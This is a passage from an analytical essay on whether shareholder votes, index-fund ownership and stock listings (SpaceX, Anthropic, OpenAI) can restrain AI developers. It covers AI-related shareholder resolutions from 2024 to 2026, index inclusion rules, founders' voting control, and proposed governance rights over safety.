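
Founders' votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. A company may exclude a proposal if its most recent support was below 5 percent after one vote in the past five years, below 15 percent after two, or below 25 percent after three or more. Alphabet's training data proposal got about 12 percent at its second vote, so Alphabet could exclude it in 2027. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says the proposal can return, but it wrongly applies the 15 percent threshold only after a third vote. Without the founders' votes, support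 would have exceeded 25 percent.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The table covers 25 votes. The 2024 Alphabet figures come from the company's *Form 8-K* (2024). *Meta AGM Results*, by the newsletter writer corpgov, is the source for outside support at Meta in 2026. The outside figures for the 2024 misinformation votes come from *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) by Open MIC, which campaigned for those resolutions.

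| Company and year | Request | Lead filer | In favor | Outside support | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 17.6% | 46% | Opposed |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 29% | Opposed, citing its AI Principles |
| Meta 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | about 17.5%* | 56% | Opposed |
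| Meta 2025 | Report on deepfakes in child exploitation | – | 6.5% | 21% | Opposed |
| Alphabet 2025, 2026 | Report on AI training data | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.4%, 12.3% | 38% in 2026 | Opposed, citing existing oversight |
| Meta 2025, 2026 | Report on AI training data | National Legal and Policy Center | 9.9%, 10.2% | 32%, 33% | Opposed |
| Microsoft 2024 | Report on AI training data | National Legal and Policy Center | about 36% | | Opposed |
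| Amazon 2025 | Report on AI training data | – | Failed | | Opposed |
| Apple 2025 | Report on AI training data | National Legal and Policy Center | Failed | | Opposed |
| Meta 2026 | Assess data protection in AI chatbots | – | 6.6% | 21% | Opposed |
| Alphabet 2024 | AI principles and board oversight | – | 7.4% | about 19%* | Opposed; created a risk committee in October 2025 |
| Alphabet 2026 | Add AI to the audit committee's duties | SHARE, for a United Church of Canada pension plan | 3.7% | 12% | Opposed, citing the new committee |
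| Amazon 2025 | Board oversight of AI and human rights | – | Failed | | Opposed |
| Apple 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO, a union federation | 37.5% | | Opposed |
| Amazon 2026 | Workers' advisory council on AI | – | 0.001% | | Opposed |
| Alphabet 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-targeted ads | – | 18.6% | about 48%* | Opposed |
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on religious and political bias in AI | – | 0.5% | about 1%* | Opposed |
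| Microsoft 2025 | Report on misuse of AI and cloud services, including by militaries | 60 shareholders | over 26% | | Opposed |
| Amazon 2025, 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI's energy use | – | 20.1%, 18.4% | | Opposed, citing existing disclosures |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI's energy use | Trillium | 7.4% | 23% | Opposed, citing existing disclosures |
| Meta 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI's energy use | – | 6.9% | 22% | Opposed, citing existing disclosures |
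| Alphabet 2026 | Report on AI's water use | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 5% | Opposed, citing existing reports |

A dash means the vote record does not name the filer. Asterisks mark estimates that use the split between insiders and outsiders from another vote. Outside support is blank for Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because no founder of those companies has a majority of the votes.

Glass Lewis puts average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. Part of the decline reflects a broader fall in support for shareholder proposals. Average support for all such proposals at S&P 100 companies fell from 17.1 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2025, according to Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025).

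The mix of proposals also changed, so repeated proposals are a better guide to the trend in support. Support for the training data report hardly moved at Alphabet or Meta, but support for the misinformation report at Alphabet fell by almost half in two years. Among outsiders, it fell from 46 percent to between 24 and 29 percent, depending again on which Class B holders count as insiders.

### No vote on racing or catastrophic risk

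Eight of the 25 votes concerned data or privacy, five energy or water, and four misinformation or deepfakes. Three were about board oversight, two about workers' concerns, two about advertising or bias, and one about military and other misuse. None was specifically about catastrophic risk, and none would have asked a developer to slow down.

The misinformation proposal at Alphabet came closest. In the text published by the shareholder coalition ICCR, the filers object to "rapid development and deployment" of generative AI without "parallel assessments" of the threats to the company and society. This is a complaint about racing, but they asked only for a report on misinformation. According to a summary by Futu, Arjuna Capital's case for the 2024 version also mentioned economy-wide risks, so it included a version of the portfolio argument.

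The board oversight duties proposed at Alphabet in 2026 could have included considering catastrophic risk. *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI, gives the proposal's wording, which covers "responsible development and deployment" and risks to human rights. Only about 12 percent of outside votes were in favor. Glass Lewis suggests that some investors may have objected to giving the job to an already busy audit committee.

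Filers choose subjects where they can point to harm that has already happened, such as lawsuits over training data or a chatbot's false answers. They also tend to hold small stakes. The 56 filers of the 2026 Microsoft shareholder proposal on misuse together hold just over $300 million of its stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), or about 0.01% of the company at a conservative valuation of $3 trillion.

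### How the largest managers voted

In the year to June 2024, which included the Meta and Alphabet votes on misinformation, Vanguard supported none of the 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at US companies. BlackRock supported about 4 percent of such proposals worldwide. Both managers said many proposals were too prescriptive or had little to do with a company's financial value. Vanguard therefore almost certainly opposed the misinformation report at Meta, though most votes by outside shareholders favored it.

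Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said in 2024 that it would support the AFL-CIO's request at Apple. In 2023, it had called on boards to take responsibility for AI and on companies to be open about how they use it. Its support fits the theory of universal owners better than Vanguard's record does.

Vote totals show a little more about how the Big Three index managers voted. BlackRock had about 355 million votes at Alphabet in 2026. If Vanguard and State Street each own the same percentage of Alphabet's voting shares as of all its shares, they had roughly 460 million and 200 million votes. The water report proposal received only 185 million votes in favor, so none of the three can have cast all its votes for it. The AI oversight proposal received 461 million, too few for both BlackRock and Vanguard to have cast all their votes for it.

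These sums are not enough to determine how the Big Three voted on the training data resolution, which received 1.5 billion votes. But Vanguard's record in 2024 makes its support unlikely. If all three opposed it, more than half of the remaining outside votes must have been in favor.

### Resolutions that may have changed something

Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and the committee met only once that year. Alphabet then cited it as a reason to reject the 2026 proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this proposal as the only one that could be said to have influenced the company. That is doubtful, because the deadline for 2026 proposals was in December and Alphabet may have created the committee before it received this one. The similar proposal in 2024 could have had some influence.

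In 2025, Microsoft shareholders filed a proposal on misuse, and that September the company cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and employees had protested for months, so the resolution was at most one source of pressure. Shareholders will vote on the request again on December 8, 2026.

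Vote totals do not measure the influence that shareholders exert in private. Filers sometimes withdraw a proposal because the company has agreed to part of it, and the public may never learn the terms.

### Indifference to AI risk, or distrust of resolutions

The low support could mean that diversified investors do not see AI as a threat to their portfolios, or that they do but think resolutions are the wrong way to deal with it.

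Outside shareholders don't seem to oppose resolutions in general. In 2026, an estimated 96 percent of outside votes at Alphabet and 85 percent at Meta favored giving every share one vote, though the founders were certain to defeat both proposals. Outside shareholders also protested through a director election at Alphabet, where John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee, won 85 percent of all votes but only about 54 percent of those outside Class B.

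Investors may still distrust resolutions that tell a board how to manage AI. Glass Lewis takes this view, partly because the proposal for a workers' AI council at Amazon got just 0.001 percent of the vote. That result is weak evidence, though, because someone probably raised the proposal from the floor, after most shareholders had already voted on forms that didn't include it. Quartr counts five shareholder proposals at the meeting, while Amazon's proxy statement listed four. If the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, more proposals may be raised from the floor. The SEC also wants to give management more freedom to vote other shareholders' proxies on such proposals.

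The votes on training data are not a good test of the portfolio argument. A developer that trains on copyrighted books can lose money in lawsuits, so even an investor who owned only Alphabet shares would have a reason to want the report.

The proposals on AI's energy use are a better test of the portfolio argument, because emissions from data centers harm other companies in the portfolio. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that filers at all three companies asked for reports on how each would meet its climate commitments despite AI's growing demand for energy. About a fifth of outside votes at each company were in favor, including at Amazon, where no founder could have blocked a majority. Most diversified investors did not vote for a report even on climate change, the best-developed case for the portfolio argument.

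Some of these investors may have thought that another report would not reduce emissions, or worried about the legal and political risks of activism. Their votes are a reason not to rely on them to restrain AI developers, but do not show that they consider the danger small. A vote on asking a developer to finish its safety tests before releasing a model would be better evidence of their views, particularly at Amazon or Microsoft, where outside shareholders could win.

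## Whether stock market listings bring in investors able to restrain developers

Index funds have owned Alphabet, Amazon and Meta for years, but until 2026 they could not buy shares in SpaceX or Anthropic directly. On a hopeful view, stock market listings will bring diversified investors into the newer developers, and restraint will follow. The argument has three steps:

1. Index funds have to buy the newly listed shares, so diversified investors become owners.
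2. The shares carry votes that can change what the developer does.
3. Fund managers use those votes, and their meetings with directors, to press for restraint.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | June 12, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | Expected in 2027 |
| Nasdaq-100 | Joined July 7, 2026 | Joins December 21, 2026 | – |
| Russell 1000 | Joined in June 2026 | Due to join after trading on December 11, 2026 | – |
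| S&P 500 | June 2027 at the earliest | Late 2027 at the earliest | – |
| Control | Elon Musk, with 82.4% of the votes | Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general vote, and the Trust elects most directors | OpenAI Foundation appoints the board |
| State of incorporation | Texas | Delaware | Delaware |

OpenAI's listing date is the least certain. It filed confidentially with the SEC on June 8 and said a listing "may be a while", according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it would be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

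### How a newly listed company enters an index

Nasdaq runs the exchange on which SpaceX and Anthropic trade. It also runs the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest nonfinancial companies on that exchange. Newly listed companies used to have to wait three months to join the index. Since May 2026, very large ones can join after 15 trading days.

According to Nasdaq's *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026), Nasdaq compares a company's full market value with those of the index's current members at the end of the company's seventh trading day. If the company ranks in the top 40, it typically joins after its fifteenth trading day, and no other company has to leave. Nasdaq announces the decision after the tenth day, according to Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market*.

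On the evening of December 3, Anthropic's tenth trading day, Nasdaq announced that the company would join the Nasdaq-100. Its fifteenth trading day is December 10, but MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that it will join on December 21, together with the changes from the index's annual review.

SpaceX reportedly made early entry to Nasdaq's index a condition of listing there rather than on the New York Stock Exchange (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*). Nasdaq competes for listings and could offer early entry to attract them. When Nasdaq (2026) consulted investors on shortening the wait to join the index, some objected that this would give the market less time to settle on a price and could direct index funds' money into unproven or overvalued companies.

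FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 1000, also changed its rules this year to admit new listings faster. SpaceX joined that index about a week after listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) explains that Anthropic listed so close to the December reviews that both index providers could wait until then to consider adding it.

The S&P 500 is slower to add newly listed companies, which must wait 12 months. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the index, considered cutting the wait to six months for the largest companies. In June it decided that exceptions "should not be granted solely based on market capitalization" (Terzo 2026, *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*). A company must also show a profit under standard accounting rules, both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined.

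Anthropic recently reported a loss, which could delay its entry to the S&P 500. Mowshowitz attributes roughly $80 billion of losses to the company's convertible notes, which became a larger liability on paper as its shares rose in value. The business itself brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Until Anthropic joins, S&P 500 funds will own it only through Amazon, Alphabet and its other shareholders in the index.

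### How much the funds will buy

Index funds cannot buy shares that founders and strategic investors keep, so most indexes give a company less weight when few of its shares trade. Nasdaq used to exclude companies with less than 10 percent of their shares available to trade. SpaceX, which sold only about 4 percent in its offering, would not have qualified.

Nasdaq has dropped its minimum for tradable shares, but its *2026 NDX Changes FAQ* (2026) describes a cap that limits the company value used for index weighting to three times the value of the tradable shares. The public bought 1.127 billion Anthropic shares, worth $136 billion at the December 3 closing price of $121.04. If only those count as tradable, Anthropic's index weight will be based on a value of $409 billion, about a quarter of its actual $1.58 trillion.

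Estimates of how much Anthropic stock the index funds will buy range from less than $5 billion to more than $19 billion. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, from Bloomberg Intelligence. *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites Investing.com for its figure, and Parekh cites JPMorgan. Business Standard reports the two broadest estimates, which were made by the bank Berenberg and the research firm Intropic.

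| Estimate | Funds it covers | Amount | Approximate number of shares | Share of Anthropic's general vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Nasdaq-100 | $4.6 billion | 38 million | 0.2% |
| Investing.com | Nasdaq-100 | $6 billion | 50 million | 0.3% |
| JPMorgan | Nasdaq-100 | over $12 billion | 99 million | 0.5–0.6% |
| Berenberg | All major indexes, first month | over $19 billion | 257 million | 1.4–1.5% |
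| Intropic | All major indexes | 29% of the offering | 239 million | 1.3–1.4% |

The share counts for the Nasdaq-100 estimates use the December 3 price. Berenberg and Intropic made their estimates before the offering, when Anthropic proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, 29 percent of the offering would have cost $17.7 billion, so these two estimates nearly agree.

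The Nasdaq-100 estimates are harder to reconcile. If Bloomberg Intelligence used the $83 offering price, its $4.6 billion estimate would be $6.7 billion at a share price of $121, close to Investing.com's estimate. Up to 303 million more shares can trade from December 15, when the first restrictions on sales by employees and early investors expire. If the index counted all of them, the total would rise to about $8.5 billion.

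JPMorgan's estimate is still higher, but SpaceX's entry into the indexes gives it some support. Index funds bought about $8.5 billion of SpaceX shares, equal to 11 percent of what investors had paid in its offering. The $12 billion that JPMorgan estimates for Anthropic would be 9 percent of the company's tradable shares.

This disagreement hardly matters for control. Even on the largest estimate, index funds would have about 1.5 percent of the general vote, compared with the founders' 50.1 percent. The index funds' share will grow as more stock becomes tradable. But if the Big Three index managers eventually held 18 percent of the Class A shares, about the same as their share of Amazon, they would still have only 9 percent of the general vote.

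### SpaceX's charter and bylaws

At SpaceX the public has even less of the vote. Its Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says Musk would have 82.4 percent of the votes after the offering, including about 1.3 percent from his 849.5 million Class A shares. The 556 million shares offered for $75 billion therefore carried a little under 1 percent of the votes.

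Class B holders also elect 51 percent of the directors by themselves, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A year later, Texas passed laws that let listed companies restrict lawsuits and proposals by shareholders, and SpaceX has adopted several of the restrictions:

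| What a shareholder wants to do | SpaceX's rule |
|---|---|
| Sue directors on the company's behalf | Own 3% of the shares, alone or in a group |
| Put a proposal to a vote | Own 3% of the voting shares for six months, and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes |
| Join other shareholders in a class action | Prohibited |
| Have a jury decide | Prohibited |

A 3 percent stake in SpaceX, the amount needed to sue, was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Investors who bought in the offering would together need about 70 percent of all the shares sold to reach that threshold. *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026) says that only Musk would be likely to own enough. Alphabet's stake of about 6 percent would also be enough, but Alphabet competes with xAI.

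Shareholders other than Musk together hold only 17.6 percent of the votes, so under the 67 percent rule a shareholder with a proposal must ask for Musk's support, even if the proposal is about him.

Small investors can still try to use federal Rule 14a-8 to submit shareholder proposals, although SpaceX's stricter bylaw could lead to a dispute over which rule applies. If the SEC abolishes the federal rule, investors will need at least $53 billion of stock to submit a proposal at SpaceX.

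Shareholder disputes with SpaceX go first to the Texas Business Court, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026). They go to arbitration, a private substitute for court, only if another court issues a final ruling that the Texas court cannot hear the case. Tully and several of SpaceX's critics instead describe arbitration as compulsory for all shareholder claims. The ban on class actions applies in both court and arbitration, and may matter more, because a small investor who has lost $5,000 has little reason to sue alone.

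Courts have not settled whether all of this is enforceable. SpaceX told investors that a federal court had upheld a similar 3 percent threshold at another Texas company, but that its approach to federal securities claims was untested. Anthropic and OpenAI could not easily copy the arbitration rule, because Delaware has banned compulsory arbitration of disputes about a company's internal affairs.

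Musk's pay gives him a further reason to want SpaceX to grow quickly. *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (Ervine, 2026) describes two awards totaling 1.3 billion shares, worth about $175 billion at the offering price. Both depend on market value targets. The larger award also requires a colony of a million people on Mars, and the smaller one, of 300 million shares, requires 100 terawatts of data centers in space. Musk receives nothing from either award if SpaceX misses its targets, so the awards add a convex payoff to his ordinary shares. He can vote the awarded shares before the targets are met.

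### Investors who object but have to buy

On May 13, before the listing, the California public pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State wrote to Musk about these terms. According to Tully, they called SpaceX's governance the most favorable to management "ever brought to the U.S. markets at this scale". Together they oversee more than $1 trillion.

The Council of Institutional Investors represents American pension funds, foundations and endowments with about $5.2 trillion. Its *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), dated June 9, asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least to end unequal voting within seven years. It also asked SpaceX to drop the arbitration rule, the class action ban and the 3 percent thresholds. SOC Investment Group warned that investors would lose "seemingly all of the accountability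 mechanisms" of the past half-century, according to National Law Review.

SpaceX listed three days after the Council's letter, with the dispute rules in place, and index funds were buying its shares within weeks. An investor's strongest leverage before a listing is the threat not to buy, but a fund that tracks an index cannot make that threat once the index provider has decided to admit the company.

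Some commentators are less critical of Texas law. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) says it is "not wrong" but incomplete to treat the subject only as shareholder protection. The restrictions also block lawsuits that would waste the company's money, and buyers could read about the restrictions in the prospectus. But buyers' consent is a weak defense of the restrictions when the buyer is an index fund, because the fund's savers did not choose SpaceX. Nor does that consent help people who own no shares but would be harmed by an AI accident.

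### Why index managers have little reason to press

Even if index fund managers had more votes, they might not use them. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) argue that these managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship and to defer too much to the companies whose shares they hold. At the time, BlackRock had about 45 stewardship staff, Vanguard 21 and State Street 12, and each team covered more than 10,000 companies.

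Fees give index fund managers little financial incentive to restrain developers. Suppose a manager has $5 trillion of clients' money, charges 0.05 percent a year, and is considering a campaign for stricter safety testing. If the campaign were expected to gain the manager's clients $5 billion, its fees would rise by $2.5 million a year. The campaign would not attract new customers either, because a rival tracking the same indexes would earn the same return for its clients without paying for a campaign.

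The manager can also lose business. In March 2024, Texas's public school fund said it would withdraw $8.5 billion from BlackRock, which it accused of boycotting oil and gas companies. At a fee of 0.05 percent, losing a client of that size costs a manager $4.25 million a year, more than the safety campaign would earn it. Companies also hire index managers to run their employees' retirement plans, which Bebchuk and Hirst see as another reason for managers to avoid offending executives.

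This theory predicts some stewardship, but too little. Managers have more reason to act on a risk to the whole market than on a problem at one company. In the example, if a $20 billion stake in one developer gained 1 percent in value, the manager's fees would rise by only $100,000 a year. The Big Three have also put some pressure on companies over carbon emissions, but they did so when many clients wanted it and they faced less legal risk.

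### The legal risks of pressing harder

An investor with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must report its stake to the SEC. Passive investors can use a short form, Schedule 13G. Those trying to influence control of the company must use Schedule 13D, which requires much more detail and faster updates. A manager with thousands of holdings could hardly operate if it had to use Schedule 13D.

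In February 2025, SEC staff narrowed their view of which investors count as passive. An investor can still explain its views to a company and vote as it likes, but it may lose eligibility to file the short ownership disclosure form if it pressures management, for example by making its support for directors depend on the company adopting its recommendation. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the change.

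The guidance restricts index managers most at the companies where they have the most votes. BlackRock and Vanguard each own more than 5 percent of Amazon and Alphabet. Either could lose the right to use Schedule 13G if it told Amazon's directors that it would oppose their reelection unless Amazon attached safety conditions to its next investment in Anthropic. The manager could vote against the directors without warning, but Amazon might then not know what the manager wanted.

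Many smaller institutions rely on proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, to tell them how to vote. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on these firms and the Federal Trade Commission to look into possible antitrust violations. He also asked the SEC to consider whether investors who follow the same adviser might be acting as a group, in which case their stakes could count together toward the 5 percent threshold. Glass Lewis had already said that from 2027 it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations. These changes make it harder for scattered investors to vote the same way, which is the only way they can have influence at a company with a controlling founder.

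The Texas-led antitrust suit over coal threatens the Big Three more directly. The states object to the managers' votes, their meetings with coal companies and their membership of climate groups, which are ordinary tools of stewardship. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the states' legal arguments in May 2025. A judge let most of the case continue that August, deciding only that the allegations could amount to a violation if proved.

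An index manager that asked every frontier developer to slow down would invite a similar claim. Asking one developer to follow its own published safety policy would be much safer legally, because a developer can test a model properly without any agreement about how much AI the industry produces. The legal risk is therefore greatest for requests that could slow the race itself and least for requests about care at a single company.

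### What a prospectus makes public

A listing can also restrain a developer, regardless of who holds the votes, by forcing it to publish information that regulators, journalists and competitors can use. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's computing contracts, its founders' control and the growth of its business comes from its listing documents.

These documents also contain safety information. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI development. In its amended prospectus of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

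Investors were not deterred, and Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 34 percent above the offering price, according to Faisal. Many things affect an opening price, but investors deciding whether to buy the shares could easily see faster AI research as good news.

Investors can also sue over important false statements in a prospectus, but the Council of Institutional Investors points out that to sue under the main provision, they must show that they bought shares issued under that prospectus. Once early investors start selling their older shares, nobody can tell these from the new ones. SpaceX let some holders sell within two or three months of the listing, instead of the usual six, which shortened the period in which buyers could be sure they could sue under this provision.

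Disclosure under securities law also depends on whether information would matter to someone buying the company's shares, not to everyone else. A developer might have to report a lawsuit that could cost it $10 billion but not a near miss that endangered only the public. And a developer writes its prospectus to sell shares. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

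### The pressure of a public share price

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety," this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said OpenAI still had work to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate.

If public shareholders restrained developers, a developer concerned about safety would have a reason to list sooner. Altman evidently expects a listing to make safety work harder. But OpenAI could have had other reasons to delay its listing, and the delay did not mean it was slowing down. According to Kitson, OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, and hoped to complete the deal before Anthropic listed.

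A daily share price shows shareholders what caution costs them. Between November 24 and December 3, Anthropic's shares rose from $81.91 to $121.04, adding more than $9 billion to each co-founder's stake. A delay to a new model could reverse such a gain within hours. Employees would see the effect on their own savings, and the company might find it harder to attract new hires by offering shares. The founders' votes protect them from being dismissed over a falling price, but not from these financial losses or hiring problems.

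Listing also raises money for more computing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", which matters "if you believe compute is a competitive advantage". Anthropic sold about $92 billion of new shares to the public, which would pay for more than four years of its research and development computing at the early 2026 rate. Index funds usually buy from other shareholders, so little of their money goes directly to the developer. But they must buy at any price, which helps keep the share price high and lets the developer sell fewer shares to raise the same amount next time.

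Listing spreads ownership. When employees and early investors sell to index funds, more of the developer belongs to people who would suffer from damage outside the company, and the sellers can diversify their own holdings. Both changes bring premise 2, that diversified investors own the developers, closer to being true, but the same people remain in control.

### Pollution at public and private companies

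If listing made companies more careful about harm to others, public companies should pollute less than similar private ones. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster tested this in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), using US greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016. They studied this because the number of publicly traded US companies had halved in 20 years.

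The study found that independent private companies, meaning those not backed by investment firms such as private equity funds, were less likely than public companies to pollute and to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies backed by investment firms did not differ from public ones in either respect. These comparisons account for industry, location, year and many company characteristics.

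The result suggests that having outside investors who want a return may matter more than whether the shares trade on an exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from outside investors long before either prepared to list, so they resemble the study's investor-backed companies more than its independent ones. The study therefore gives little reason to expect listing to make much difference for them in either direction.

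Shive and Forster also found that public companies with more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions. This is more encouraging for the portfolio argument and consistent with research on the Big Three and carbon emissions. But funds may simply prefer cleaner companies, and independent private companies may differ from public ones in ways the study could not measure. Greenhouse gases are also a steady by-product that companies can measure every year, while the worst AI accidents would be rare and might have no precedent.

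### Votes that would make a difference

The most common proposal, one vote per share, would not be enough to let other investors restrain Musk at SpaceX. He owns about 42 percent of the company. If holders of four-fifths of the other shares voted, more than 90 percent of their votes would have to go against him to defeat him. At Anthropic, removing the founders' special share would still leave the Trust in control of most board seats.

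The Council's seven-year limit would end Musk's extra votes in 2033, which could be too late if the most dangerous period of AI development comes in the next few years.

A narrower right could do more. A developer's charter could require a separate vote, excluding the founders' shares, before the company weakened its published safety policy or dismissed its outside evaluators. If the Big Three came to own 18 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares, they would have about 22 percent of such a vote because the founders' Class A shares would not count, and that would be enough to decide a close vote. Shareholders could use this right only to stop the company from becoming less careful, so investors seeking quick profits could not use it to cut safety spending.

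Outside shareholders could also have their own seat on the board. Italian law already requires listed companies to reserve at least one seat for a candidate of minority shareholders. If Anthropic took that seat from the three its founders now control, the founders would have two. With one of the Trust's seats vacant, as in October 2026, the outside shareholders' director would hold the deciding vote instead of the chief executive.

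Such rights would help only if investors used them to restrain developers, which is doubtful given the low support for past AI resolutions. Pension funds that vote their own shares may be more willing to act than index managers because they do not have to win clients, and some objected publicly to SpaceX's terms. At SpaceX, the funds' best remaining option is to challenge the bylaws in court.

Index providers could impose conditions before a company lists, while its founders still want something from investors. S&P Dow Jones Indices barred newly listed companies with unequal voting rights from the S&P 500 in 2017, but dropped the rule in 2023. A provider could instead admit such companies only if they gave outside shareholders a separate vote on safety. No single fund manager would then have to confront a founder or pay for a campaign. The provider would risk losing business to a rival index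 with easier terms, as Nasdaq's competition for SpaceX suggests. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so investors and index providers still have time to ask for such terms.
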